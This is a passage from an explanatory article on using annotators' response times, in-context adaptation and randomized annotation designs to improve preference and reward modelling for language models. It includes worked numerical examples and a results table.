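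They tested it on 13,793 choices by 98 people between money now and more money later, trying to recover the relative weights that people on average gave to the amount and the delay. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the method reached 0.998 and Bradley-Terry about 0.994, which left little room for improvement over Bradley-Terry. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) used a real set of image comparisons but had to simulate both the choices and the times.

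### Adapting to a new person from examples

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses response times for a different purpose. It trains a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict the next choice by an unfamiliar type of person from a few of their earlier choices, without retraining.

The theory covers a simplified transformer with one layer. For each example, the transformer multiplies the difference between the two responses' features by 1 or −1, depending on which one the person chose. It then averages the results and applies a fixed linear transformation to estimate the person's weights. A linear transformation fails here because the average doesn't grow in proportion to the weights. If there is one feature and it always differs by 1, the average is 0.46 for a person whose weight is 1 and only 0.96 for a person whose weight is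 4. A transformation that is correct for the first person estimates the second person's weight as 2.1, so it predicts an 89% chance that they choose the response with the higher feature value, when the true probability is 98%.

Response times fix this. With b = 0.5, the drift-diffusion model implies that

score gap = ½ · (average choice) / (average time),

where a choice counts as 1 or −1. This ratio is proportional to the weights, so a linear transformation can recover them. The proof needs many people of the same type to answer each question, because it relies on averages.

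The paper's claim that adaptation from choices alone is fundamentally impossible is stronger than what it proves. If one person makes enough varied choices and follows the Bradley-Terry model, ordinary logistic regression recovers that person's weights. The obstacle in the proof is the simplified transformer's fixed linear step, whereas the limits on anonymous, pooled labels apply to any method.

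The experiments did show a benefit. The table gives accuracy on simulated choices and on a real experiment in which 42 people chose between gambles over snacks:

| Test | Familiar people, choices only | Familiar, with times | New people, choices only | New, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, simplified transformer | 93.6% | 87.8% | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| Simulated, GPT-2 | 92.5% | 90.5% | 69.4% | 87.5% |
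| Snacks, GPT-2 with 16 examples | 67.5% | 71.0% | 63.1% | 70.5% |

In the simulations, response times helped with new types of people but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar types. In the snack experiment, they helped with both. That experiment used each person's own snack ratings as features, and a chatbot developer wouldn't have equivalent ratings. None of the tests involved text, where response times would also include reading time.

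### Reasons and random assignment

Asking annotators to explain their choices is the most direct way to discover that two objectives are in balance. If half of them mention candor and the other half kindness, the even split reflects competing objectives rather than indifference. But annotators may not know what swayed them. Someone who preferred an answer because it was longer may sincerely call it more thorough.

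Random assignment doesn't depend on what people know about themselves. For example, showing each pair in a random order separates the effect of quality from a habit of picking the first response. If the log-odds of choosing A are 1.0 when A comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, the responses contribute 0.6 and the order adds or subtracts 0.4. Assigning prompts at random similarly removes confounding by users' aims. Neither method separates quality from a default preference for a feature of the response itself, such as its length.

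A developer can find differences that nobody noticed by randomizing how much help annotators get. Xing proposes experiments that vary evaluation time, access to information and AI assistance. Suppose a random half of the annotators receive a list of factual errors in each response. If they choose B 80% of the time while the others still split evenly, the tie came from missing information. The list could also bias them by exaggerating the importance of errors or leaving some out. Giving another group the list with a reminder to judge the whole response would show how much the result depends on how the developer presents the help.
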